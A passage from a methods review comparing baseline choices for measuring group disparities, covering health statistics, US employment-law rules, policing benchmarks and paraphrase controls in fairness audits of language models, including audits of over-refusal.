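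Their other objection, which is easier to verify, is that the missing standard errors become a bigger problem when a model includes interactions between race and gender. With White men as the reference, a reader can get the expected result for White women with one addition, but needs two for women of any other race, and usually can't work out the standard error. This makes the results hardest to extract for the people research on disadvantage is often about.

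There are still good reasons to use a dominant group. If it is also the largest, its rate is usually the most stable, so comparisons with it are more precise. Johfre and Freese see this as a drawback, because the comparisons in the table then have smaller standard errors than the ones left out. The benefit is smaller for audits of language models than for health surveys, because auditors who write their own prompts can send as many for the smallest group as for the largest. The advantage returns when they study real conversations, where some groups may have few users.

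A dominant-group baseline also measures disadvantage directly. To find out whether a model treats Black applicants worse than White ones, an auditor has to compare those two groups, because an average would obscure the difference between them. SHADAC, a health policy research centre at the University of Minnesota, says that the most socially advantaged group and the best-performing group are two widely used benchmarks, and that analysts rarely document why they chose a particular group. Johfre and Freese accept that researchers may have a theoretical reason for the comparison, but expect them to name the reference group.

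This second argument works only if the dominant group does better on the measured outcome. In the infant mortality table, White mothers are the dominant group, but two other groups have lower rates. With the White rate as the baseline, the gap for infants of White mothers is zero by definition, and only the minus signs beside the other two groups show that a better result is attainable.

Johfre and Freese propose a rule with five steps, in which the researcher uses the first step that applies:

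1. If theory makes one category the natural starting point, use that category. The control group in an experiment is the clearest example.
2. If the other categories are all changes from or to a single category, use that one. For marital status, this is "married", because people become divorced or widowed by leaving marriage, and never-married people have not entered it.
3. If the categories rank a quantity, such as age or education, use the lowest.
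4. If one category is the negation of another, such as "not employed", use the negation.
5. Otherwise, use the category with the lowest predicted outcome, so that all the printed differences are positive.

Race and gender usually fall under the last step. Johfre and Freese ask researchers to be especially careful before using the first step to justify a dominant group as the reference point. A pay gap between men and women, for instance, may reflect advantages for men as well as disadvantages for women, so theory does not make men's pay the natural reference point.

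They also suggest doing without a reference group. Researchers can compare each group with the mean or with everyone else, as in the contrasts of the previous section, or print the predicted result for each group. In the same survey, married people rated their social position at 6.40 and unmarried people at 6.09. After adjustment for household income, the ratings were 6.27 and 6.24. Readers can see both levels and the gap between them, and neither group is the standard. For a refusal audit, this would mean printing every group's refusal rate, ideally with quasi-variances, which let readers test the difference between any two groups.

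### Where the two sets of advice conflict

Keppel and colleagues recommend using the more favourable rate as the baseline when comparing two groups. Johfre and Freese prefer to choose a reference group for a theoretical reason or to use none at all, and otherwise use the group with the lowest predicted outcome. In an audit that counts refusals, this fallback selects the same group as Keppel and colleagues' rule, because the group with the lowest refusal rate is also the best treated.

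The two recommendations conflict if the auditor counts answers instead. In the invented audit, the model answers 96% of group C's requests and 91% of group D's. Keppel and colleagues' guideline makes C the baseline, so D has a shortfall of 5 points. Johfre and Freese's last step makes D the baseline, so C has an advantage of 5 points. The gap is the same size, but the first version suggests that the model should treat D better, while the second presents D's results as the ordinary level of service. Counting adverse events, which Keppel and colleagues recommend for relative comparisons across indicators, would remove the conflict.

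Some model behaviour has no favourable direction. The Princeton audit scored ChatGPT's election answers by which party they favoured, so a lower score was neither better nor worse. Keppel and colleagues' guideline does not apply to such a scale. Johfre and Freese's last step would select whichever group of users received the most Democratic-leaning answers, only because the researchers happened to give that side the negative numbers. Johfre and Freese's first step is more useful here because the researchers wanted to know how memory affected the answers, which made answers with memory off a natural control.

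The advice differs partly because officials and sociologists have different purposes. Officials who have promised to eliminate a disparity need a rate to aim for, and the best group's rate shows that a better result is attainable. Sociologists often want to describe how groups differ without implying that any group is the standard. An auditor may want to set a target or describe differences, and should make clear which when explaining the choice of baseline.

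### What US health agencies use now

Healthy People 2030 measures disparities from the group with the most favourable rate. Huang and colleagues, writing for NCHS, part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), explain why the programme does not use three other reference points. Its targets are set for the whole population, so some groups may have met them from the start. The total population rate depends on the mix of groups. Comparisons with the largest group may mean little because smaller groups often have better results. CDC's *Healthy People 2030 Methods* also states that there is "no single, gold-standard measure of health disparities", and the programme reports six measures.

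These six can disagree even with the same reference group. In 2018, Asian people had the lowest suicide rate, about 6.7 per 100,000, and White people had a rate of 18.1. By 2022 the difference between these two rates had fallen from 11.4 to 10.7, which Huang and colleagues classify as narrowing, but their ratio showed little or no detectable change. Over the same period, the difference between the highest and lowest group rates widened from 15.5 to 20.2.

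NCHS also partly accounts for the uncertainty about which group has the best rate. It simulates the group rates many times, allowing for their sampling error, recalculates the disparities each time, and uses the results to compute confidence intervals.

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the same government department as CDC, mostly used fixed reference groups in its *2023 National Healthcare Quality and Disparities Report Appendixes* (2023). These included men, White people, people with any private insurance, people with any college education and people with incomes of at least four times the poverty guideline. AHRQ explained in one passage that the reference was the largest subgroup or the one that often received the best care, and in another that it was typically the best-performing subgroup.

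AHRQ counts a group's care as better or worse than the reference group's only if the difference is statistically significant and at least 10% in relative terms. In the 2022 edition of its *National Healthcare Quality and Disparities Report*, the fixed reference group, White patients, did not always receive the best care. Asian patients received better care than White patients on 48 of 172 measures, worse care on another 48, and about the same on 76. If the baseline had been the best-served group on each measure, White patients would have fallen short on the 48 where Asian patients received better care.

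The disparities in 2018 suicide rates would look very different under the two agencies' baselines. When each group is compared with the lowest rate, as in Healthy People 2030, White people had the second-largest disparity of the seven groups. AHRQ's list uses White people as the reference, and against that baseline only American Indians and Alaska Natives had a higher rate, while the other five groups had lower ones.

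AHRQ uses other baselines to compare states. Its map of healthcare quality compares each state with the national rate. AHRQ also calculates an "achievable benchmark" for each measure, the average result of the best-performing 10% of states. Like the best-group baseline, this shows what is attainable, but it is less sensitive to one unusually good or lucky result. An auditor comparing 20 language models could likewise set a ceiling on over-refusal at the average of the two lowest rates.

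## Baselines used in discrimination law and policing audits

In US employment law, a baseline has helped determine whether an employer must justify a hiring test. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover tests, interviews, background checks and all other ways of choosing staff. The Guidelines rest on the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice that disproportionately screens out one group can be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine, which Congress later wrote into statute, to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*

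### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule (EEOC, 2024), an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate. EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* gives an example with four groups. The last two columns of the table below add rejections to that example.

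| Group | Hired | Ratio to highest hiring rate | Rejected | Ratio to lowest rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1.00 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black | 51% | 0.85 | 49% | 1.23 |
| Hispanic | 48% | 0.80 | 52% | 1.30 |
| American Indian | 45% | 0.75 | 55% | 1.38 |

Only the American Indian ratio is below 0.80. If the baseline were the unweighted mean of the four hiring rates (51%), that ratio would be 0.88 and every group would pass.

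The rule's baseline is the highest selection rate of any group, which need not be the rate for White applicants or men. OFCCP's *Employee Selection Procedures*, from the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, likewise defines the favoured group as whichever one has the higher selection rate. The Guidelines generally require employers to compare only groups that make up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the applicants.

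The ratio is unreliable when few people apply. In another of the EEOC examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%). The ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more Black applicant and one fewer White applicant would have made the Black rate higher. The agencies would not infer adverse impact from these numbers alone. Even if the employer's true hiring rate were 20% for both groups, chance would put the Black rate below four-fifths of the White rate in roughly a third of hiring rounds this size.

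A significance test would prevent most of these false alarms, but it often misses a large real difference when the employer hires few people. The agencies therefore chose a simple ratio as their main measure. They use significance tests mainly for large samples, where a ratio above 0.8 can still amount to adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

### Rejections instead of selections

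If the agencies compared rejection rates and set the limit at 1.25, the inverse of 0.8, the ratio in the first example would exceed it for Hispanic applicants as well as American Indians. The agencies acknowledge in their guidance that the selection ratio can miss a disparity. They give the example of an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic White people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, which is well above the 0.8 limit. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies said they would treat this as adverse impact.

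Comparing rejection rates has its own problem, because the disparity can appear to grow when an employer lowers the pass mark, even if nobody's score changes. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) shows this with invented test scores. At a high pass mark, 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail, so the ratio of pass rates is 63/80 = 0.79, just under four-fifths. When the employer lowers the pass mark, only 5% and 13% fail. The ratio of pass rates rises to 0.92, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio of failure rates worsens from 1.85 to 2.60.

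Scanlan concludes that neither ratio measures how far apart the groups are, and he criticises Keppel and colleagues for simply standardising on adverse outcomes. He proposes estimating the distance between the groups' average scores in standard deviations instead. In US income data for 2004, Black people were 2.08 times as likely as White people to be below 125% of the poverty line and 2.48 times as likely to be below 75% of it, but his estimate was 0.54 standard deviations at both thresholds. The estimate assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. An auditor who sees only refusals and answers can't check that assumption. The estimate is also a poor guide to how many extra refusals users receive.

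### Federal enforcement since 2025

The federal government has been withdrawing support for disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to deprioritise enforcement. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth, notes that the order makes it hard for the EEOC to investigate hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally, even though the agency had made AI in hiring a strategic focus.

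In June 2026 the Justice Department told the EEOC that its Guidelines are unconstitutional. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), disparate effects should matter only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. Employers would need to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would produce a smaller one. This adds a second baseline, since a plaintiff would have to compare the employer's practice with an alternative as well as one group with another.

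The Guidelines were still in effect when the department issued this opinion. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion does not amend Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act, or end private and state-law claims. But several agencies have since acted:

- The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring regulations from 31 July, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports.
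- In August, the Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal histories, which Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, covers.

The EEOC also plans to rescind its own interpretive rules in the Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, the National Law Review reports. Other agencies could still apply the Guidelines. The proposal had gone to the White House for review as of the latest report, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. According to Seyfarth, the commission has also voted to propose ending its collection of workforce demographic data. Ending the collection would leave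 outside researchers with less information for calculating any baseline.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 uses the same calculation as the four-fifths rule without adopting its threshold. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For tools that accept or reject people, the impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For tools that give scores, it is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample, divided by the highest such share of any group.

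The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the result could support a claim under other laws. Unlike the federal Guidelines, the city also requires ratios for combinations of sex and race, such as Black women.

Comparing the shares of each group that score above the median can understate the disparity at the employer's actual cutoff. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores whose averages are half a standard deviation apart. About 60% of one group and 40% of the other score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.67. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of the higher-scoring group and applies the same cutoff to everyone, it interviews 1.6% of the other group, and the ratio is 0.32.

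New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that enforcement was ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Local Law 144 is a city law, so the EEOC's rescission of the federal Guidelines would not repeal it.

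### Whom the police could have stopped

Employers know who applied for a job, but researchers who study police stops usually know only who was stopped, not who could have been. They call this the benchmark problem. In the 1990s, the psychologist John Lamberth had observers count cars on the New Jersey Turnpike. Black people were in about 13.5% of all cars and 15% of cars breaking traffic laws, but in about 35% of the cars that police stopped. The disparity was similar whether the baseline was all cars or only those breaking traffic laws.

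The choice of baseline reversed the finding in a study of police stops in New York. Greg Ridgeway examined about 500,000 pedestrian stops from 2006 for the research organisation RAND, in *Analysis of Racial Disparities in the New York Police Department's Stop, Question, and Frisk Practices* (2007). Black people accounted for 53% of the stops.

| Baseline | Black people's share of stops, compared with the baseline | Main assumption |
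|---|---|---|
| City residents | More than twice as high | All residents are equally exposed to police and equally likely to give cause for a stop |
| People arrested | About the same | Arrests are themselves unbiased |
| Descriptions of crime suspects | 20% to 30% lower | Police mainly stop people for the kinds of crime that produce descriptions |

None of these assumptions is safe. If officers arrest Black people too readily, the second baseline, arrests, contains the bias it is meant to reveal. The third assumption is doubtful because officers also stop people for offences with no witness. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss (2007) also used arrests as a baseline for earlier New York stops, but they adjusted for precinct and found that police stopped Black and Hispanic people more often than White people.

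Another approach compares each officer with colleagues who work in similar places at similar times. Ridgeway and MacDonald (2009) applied it to the 2006 data and flagged 15 of nearly 3,000 officers for stopping an unusually high share of Black or Hispanic people. This method can identify individual officers who need attention, but it assumes that their colleagues are an acceptable standard. It would therefore flag nobody in a department where every officer was equally biased.

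Grogger and Ridgeway (2006), in *Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops From Behind a Veil of Darkness*, avoid estimating who was on the road. Officers can see a driver's race less easily after dark, so if they are profiling drivers, the Black share of stops should be higher in daylight. To keep the mix of drivers similar, the researchers use only the early evening hours that are light in summer and dark in winter. The measure is an odds ratio:

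(Black stops ÷ other stops in daylight) ÷ (Black stops ÷ other stops in darkness)

If 50% of the drivers stopped at 6:30 p.m. were Black when it was light and 45% when it was dark, the odds ratio would be 1.00/0.82 = 1.22, which would suggest profiling. A ratio of 1 would suggest no profiling.

The veil-of-darkness test compares the Black share of drivers stopped in daylight with the share stopped after dark at the same time of day. It assumes that darkness changes what officers can see but not who drives or how they drive at a given hour. It also misses bias that does not depend on seeing the driver, such as heavier patrols in Black neighbourhoods, because that bias affects stops by day and by night. Grogger and Ridgeway found little evidence of profiling in Oakland, California. Pierson and colleagues (2020) applied the test to a much larger national collection of stops and found that the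 Black share fell after dark, which suggests bias in daytime stops.

### Matched applications

Researchers who test employers can create the comparison themselves. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with typically White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for typically Black names. The baseline was an applicant with the same qualifications on paper, so differences in education or experience cannot explain the gap.

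The apparent size of the disparity also depends on whether the comparison uses callbacks or non-callbacks. Applicants with Black names received callbacks at 0.67 times the rate of applicants with white names, well below the four-fifths threshold, but they were only about 4% more likely to get no callback.

A matched résumé test isolates the effect of race only if the names on the résumés signal nothing else, but employers may also infer social class from them. Heckman and Siegelman argued in the 1990s that if employers believe unobserved ability varies more in one group than in the other, the measured gap can depend on whether the researchers write strong or weak résumés.

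A matched test also leaves out some disparities by design. The employer in *Griggs* required a high-school diploma, which disproportionately excluded Black applicants. If both fictitious applicants had diplomas, the employer might treat them identically and pass the test, while the four-fifths rule would flag the requirement. Conversely, the four-fifths rule can miss discrimination against a better-qualified group, because the group's qualifications may offset the discrimination in the overall selection rates. Audits that swap names in language model prompts have the same strengths and limitations as matched tests.

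### Defaults in fairness software

Auditors who don't choose a baseline may get their software's default. Fairlearn's comparison functions use the `between_groups` setting unless the user selects `to_overall`. For ratios, the default divides the lowest group rate by the highest, which gives 0.75 for the hiring example, the same ratio as under the four-fifths rule. With `to_overall`, Fairlearn divides each group's rate by the overall rate, inverts any ratio above 1, and returns the smallest result.

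That single figure can come from the best-treated group, as it can with differences. In the invented refusal audit, the figure is 0.59 and comes from group C if the overall rate is unweighted.

The Aequitas toolkit has an option to use the group with the lowest rate as the reference. This suits an audit of refusals, where the group with the lowest rate is treated best, but in an audit of hiring rates it would select the worst-treated group. In the hiring example, this option would divide every rate by the American Indian rate of 45%. White applicants would have a ratio of 1.33, outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.25, and the other groups would fall within it. With White applicants as the reference, only American Indians fall outside the range. The gap is the same in both reports, but a reader of the first report might look for a problem with how the employer treats White applicants.

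For each measure, Aequitas uses the group with the lowest value as the reference, so the reference group can change from one row of a report to the next. Auditors should therefore print the reference group's name beside every ratio.

### What carries over to auditing a model

An auditor of a language model has to decide who was at risk of a refusal. Suppose that group D makes up 5% of a model's users but receives 10% of the refusals of harmless requests. D's share of these refusals is twice its share of users. But if D also sends 10% of the harmless requests, the model refuses D's harmless requests at the average rate. Using harmless requests as the baseline is closer to comparing traffic stops with drivers than with residents, though it still assumes that the groups ask for similar things.

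The logs may also omit people who stopped using the model because of earlier refusals. Under the federal Guidelines, selection rates exclude applicants who withdraw, but employers may have to justify standards that discourage one group from applying. An auditor working with real conversations could check whether users in one group leave sooner after a refusal. Prompts written by the auditor avoid this problem but don't represent what people actually ask.

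An audit also needs to report how the model treats the comparison group. The ratio of the two groups' refusal rates is 1 whether the model refuses 60% of harmless requests from each group or 1%.

The agencies that chose the 0.8 threshold meant it to focus enforcement on serious discrepancies. The EEOC guidance states that the rule does not settle whether discrimination has occurred and does not permit discrimination of up to 20%. An auditor who applies 0.8 to a model's refusals or answers is making a new judgement, and should say who made it and whether they made it before seeing the results.

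A threshold also gives people a reason to adjust results to meet it. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was unlawful discrimination. A developer could meet a limit on the ratio of refusal rates by making a model more lenient whenever a user seems to belong to group D. Two people who sent the same request could then get different answers because of their group. Matched prompts would reveal this, so an auditor who enforces a limit on group ratios should run them too.

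## Measuring how much a model reacts to any change in wording

Matched prompts isolate the effect of a user's group only if the model answers a harmless rewording the same way as the original, and many models don't. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares models' scores on benchmark questions with their scores on paraphrases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 28 models scored worse on the paraphrases, five about the same and one better. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on paraphrased science questions than on the originals.

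Some newer models react less to rewording. In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored facts about a user, GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate stayed at 52% after paraphrasing. Gemini 3 Pro brought memories into unrelated topics 68% of the time before paraphrasing and 76% after. Auditors can't know in advance how much a model will react to rewording, so they have to measure it.

### Why a one-word edit changes two things

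An auditor can change a patient's gender by replacing "male" with "female", swapping the pronouns or choosing another name. In causal inference, a treatment has a well-defined effect only if every version of it leads to the same outcome, a condition called treatment variation irrelevance. Yang and colleagues argue that counterfactual prompts violate this condition. Every edit is a compound treatment that changes the wording along with the attribute, so "the effect of gender" has no single value.

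The causal inference literature includes three remedies for cases where the same edit can be made in different ways. Researchers can define the edit so narrowly that its versions no longer differ, try many versions and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect across versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of the third by comparing each edit with a paraphrase baseline. Their result is an average over the particular edits they tried, and another way of expressing gender could give a different average.

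### Repeating, rewording and adding text

Auditors can choose among three controls:

| Control | What the auditor sends | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The identical prompt, several times | Randomness in the model's answers |
| Paraphrase | The prompt in other words with the same meaning | Randomness and sensitivity to wording |
| Unrelated insertion | The prompt with an irrelevant sentence or detail added | Randomness and sensitivity to extra text |

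Randomness alone can substantially change a model's decisions. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent, a model that works through a case in several steps, ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Pairs of runs with the same prompt disagreed 8.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled substances, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, it ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor developer explained the ranking. An auditor therefore has to measure this rate for each model and each decision.

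Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, does not always make its answers repeatable. At temperature zero, three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer always repeated their answers, but a model accessed through an online service still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. If the product runs at a higher temperature, a test at zero also measures a different system from the one people use.

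A paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased medical cases, changing 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) flipped 6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home. Changing 60% of the tokens flipped 14%. They therefore had GPT-5.2 write a separate paraphrase for each edit that matched its share of changed tokens to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts produced no match, they used the closest paraphrase that changed fewer tokens than the edit.

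This worked well for small edits and badly for large ones. Where the original edit changed at most 5% of the tokens, 153 of 157 paraphrases matched. Where it changed more than 20%, only 43 of 196 matched, and all the others changed too little. Two edits of the same size can also differ in how much they disrupt a model. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) adds errors to texts that AI judges then score. A mixture of three kinds of noise changed the text less than the sum of their separate changes, but produced more spurious bias than any other condition.

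For the unrelated insertion, Yang and colleagues put the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" before each case. This is easy to do, but one short sentence is a weak control for an edit that rewrites half the prompt. Auditors should also check that the added text does not push answers in one direction. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) describes such a check. 26 models answered statistics questions 30 times with added context and 30 times without it, and the context did not systematically raise or lower the number of correct answers.

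Auditors can also replace the demographic detail with an irrelevant one. Bellibatlu and colleagues used the patient's eye colour. They also used an invented nationality, to see whether the model was reacting to a rare word. In a pilot, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, flipped 6 of 24 decisions. Almost as many, 5 of 24, flipped when the description stayed the same, so the 6 flips may not reflect bias. The researchers drew no conclusion from either number, because the pilot was tiny and they had accidentally reworded an instruction in the reference version.

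### Measures and tests

Yang and colleagues use five measures of how far an edit changes a model's answers. One is the flip rate. Mutual information and the phi coefficient show how well the answers before the edit predict the answers after it. The other two, Kullback–Leibler (KL) and Jensen–Shannon (JSD) divergence, compare the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log( P(k)/Q(k) ) and JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

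where P and Q are the probabilities before and after the edit, *k* runs over the possible answers, and M is the average of P and Q. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. The answer is still "yes", so the flip rate is zero, but the JSD is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

None of the five measures shows whether "yes" became more or less likely. Yang and colleagues measure that with a regression on the log-odds, which fall by 1.2 in this example.

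To test the JSD, they compute a difference for each prompt:

Δ = JSD(original, gender edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase).

A one-sided paired t-test then shows whether the average Δ is significantly above zero. The researchers test KL the same way. The other three measures give only one figure per dataset, so for these they use a bootstrap. They resample the prompts 1,000 times, keeping each prompt's gender edit and paraphrase together, and count how often the gender edit fails to have the larger effect.

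KL and JSD detect much smaller effects in simulations, but they require the model's answer probabilities, which many companies do not release. Auditors can instead sample several answers to each prompt. For open-ended text, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a test that converts sampled answers into embeddings (lists of numbers representing meaning) and compares their distributions before and after an edit.

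A control this demanding could miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues tested it on an edit certain to matter. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the model, "Is this patient male?" This positive control flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than the paraphrase did. As a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth, KL, was barely significant (p = 0.046).

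The positive control is too easy to show whether the method would detect a modest bias. Vohra and Ravikiran did better by adding artificial differences of several sizes to their triage rankings. They measured an artificial difference of 0.50 as 0.48, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.62. They measured one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the audit could not reliably detect an effect that small.

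### What happens to earlier findings

Yang and colleagues first tested two versions of the model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, leaving out questions where gender matters clinically. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the smaller version's answers, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.27). For the larger version, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, and the difference was significant (p = 0.038). That difference of 1.4 points, or about 13 questions, would no longer be significant after correcting for testing two models with two measures each, but it is a reason not to conclude that gender has no effect of its own.

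Yang and colleagues also re-analysed MedPerturb, a dataset of medical cases with the patient's gender or style of writing altered. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had reported in *The MedPerturb Dataset* that such edits affect models' treatment advice more than medical students'. Yang and colleagues used 100 of the cases and ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits (swapping gender, removing it, adding hedges such as "maybe", and adding "colourful" language such as exclamations), three yes-or-no questions, two Llama 3.1 models and five measures.

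Only 5 of the 120 results were significant against the matched paraphrase. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model. They cover only two of the questions, so they are closer to two findings than five. The gender edits had no significant effect, even compared with the fixed sentence. The size of the colourful language effect depends on the control. On the self-care question, colourful language flipped 17 percentage points more of the smaller model's answers than the paraphrase did, and 26 points more than the fixed sentence did.

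Using repeated sampling as the baseline would have led to a very different conclusion. In a separate analysis, Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt and compared the effect of each edit with the model's randomness. The edit had a larger effect in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including two gender swaps on the larger model. But 12 of those 14 were not significant against the paraphrase. The stricter baseline probably does not explain the whole drop, because the analyses used different statistics and the paraphrase test has a more demanding design.

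The re-analysis does not directly test the original comparison with humans, since nobody gave the paraphrases to medical students. Another weakness of that comparison is that Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability with mutual information, which is low whenever someone gives nearly the same answer to every case. A reader who answered "yes" to half the cases and never changed an answer would score 0.69, but an equally consistent model that answered "yes" to 99% of them would score 0.06. The models in MedPerturb did give very lopsided answers, almost never recommending self-care and almost always recommending extra tests or referrals.

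*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, avoids this problem by measuring agreement with physicians. It kept only cases where an edit to gender or tone did not change the physicians' majority view. On these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. The physicians' accuracy held steady partly because of how the researchers selected the cases. The models' falls are real and matter to a hospital that wants consistent advice, but without a paraphrase control, we can't tell whether the models reacted to gender and tone or would have reacted to any rewriting.

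The third dataset, *Q-Pain* (2021), contains descriptions of patients in pain. Researchers insert different races and genders into these descriptions, then ask a model whether to prescribe medication. Yang and colleagues repeated the original study on GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, and found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups. In four of the five, a paraphrase of similar size also had a significant effect. This casts doubt on the original finding but does not refute it, because both effects can be significant even if one is much larger.

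A second analysis of Q-Pain directly compares the effects of race edits and controls on the log-odds of treatment. Changing a White patient to an Asian one reduced GPT-2's log-odds by 0.087 relative to the fixed sentence (p < 0.001), but by only 0.004 relative to the paraphrase (p = 0.43). Both calculations used the same race edit and the same model response to it, so the choice of control alone determined whether the result was significant. Tests on two newer models found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients.

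### Equal flip rates can hide a one-directional effect

A flip rate is an unsigned measure, because it counts changed answers without regard to direction. A signed measure, such as the change in the approval rate, counts movements in opposite directions against each other. Suppose a model approves 100 of 200 loan applications from men. An auditor makes two copies of each application, one with the applicant changed to a woman and one with harmless rewording:

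| | Changed to a woman | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Approval became rejection | 30 | 15 |
| Rejection became approval | 0 | 15 |
| Flip rate | 15% | 15% |
| Approvals after the edit | 70 | 100 |

Changing the gender flips the model's answers no more often than changing the wording does, but the approval rate is 35% for women and 50% for men. An exact McNemar test can detect this difference. It uses only the answers that changed and calculates how likely such a lopsided split would be if both directions were equally likely. When all 30 flips go in the same direction, the probability is about two in a billion. At least 21 of the 30 would have to go the same way for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

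Flip rates are also insensitive to small effects when the model's answers are random. If the model approves the original with probability *p* and the edited version with probability *q*, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the chance of getting two different answers is

½ [ 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*) ] + (*q* − *p*)².

The terms in square brackets are the flip rates from repeating each version unchanged. The effect of the edit is squared, so a difference of 10 percentage points adds only one point to the flip rate. If the edit lowers the chance of approval from 50% to 40%, the expected flip rate is 50%, the same as if the auditor had sent the original twice.

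Signed tests have the opposite weakness, since they miss effects that cancel out. For example, an edit might make a model more cautious about women's heart symptoms and less cautious about their pain. In simulated audits of 300 cases, Bellibatlu and colleagues shifted the probability of a decision by 10 points in every case, and the McNemar test detected the shift 94% of the time. When they raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test gave a significant result only 5% of the time. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by reporting two counts separately when a prompt mentions a second attribute, such as "older" before "female employee". One is how many right answers become wrong, and the other is how many wrong answers become right.

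One re-analysis by Yang and colleagues is weaker because it lacks a signed test. It uses DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people whose race, gender and age vary. The developers of DiscrimEval had reported discrimination by an earlier model. In the re-analysis, changing the person from White to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, which nearly triples the odds, but none of the 14 demographic contrasts was significant against the paraphrase on either model. All five measures behind this result are unsigned, meaning they ignore the direction of a change. They could give the same result if paraphrases raised the log-odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lowered them by 1 in the rest, for an average effect of zero.

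The null result for DiscrimEval therefore shows that rewording moves individual decisions about as much as race does, but the average shift in favour of Black applicants could still be more than noise. Yang and colleagues left out the regression because each contrast compares a category with a fixed reference profile instead of swapping an attribute in both directions. But they had the log-odds for the reference, the demographic version and the paraphrase of every scenario, so they could have run a paired test of the average shift.

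They did test direction on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, and there they found a clear bias. Two Qwen3 models had to decide whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. The regression is

Δ = β*d* + ε,

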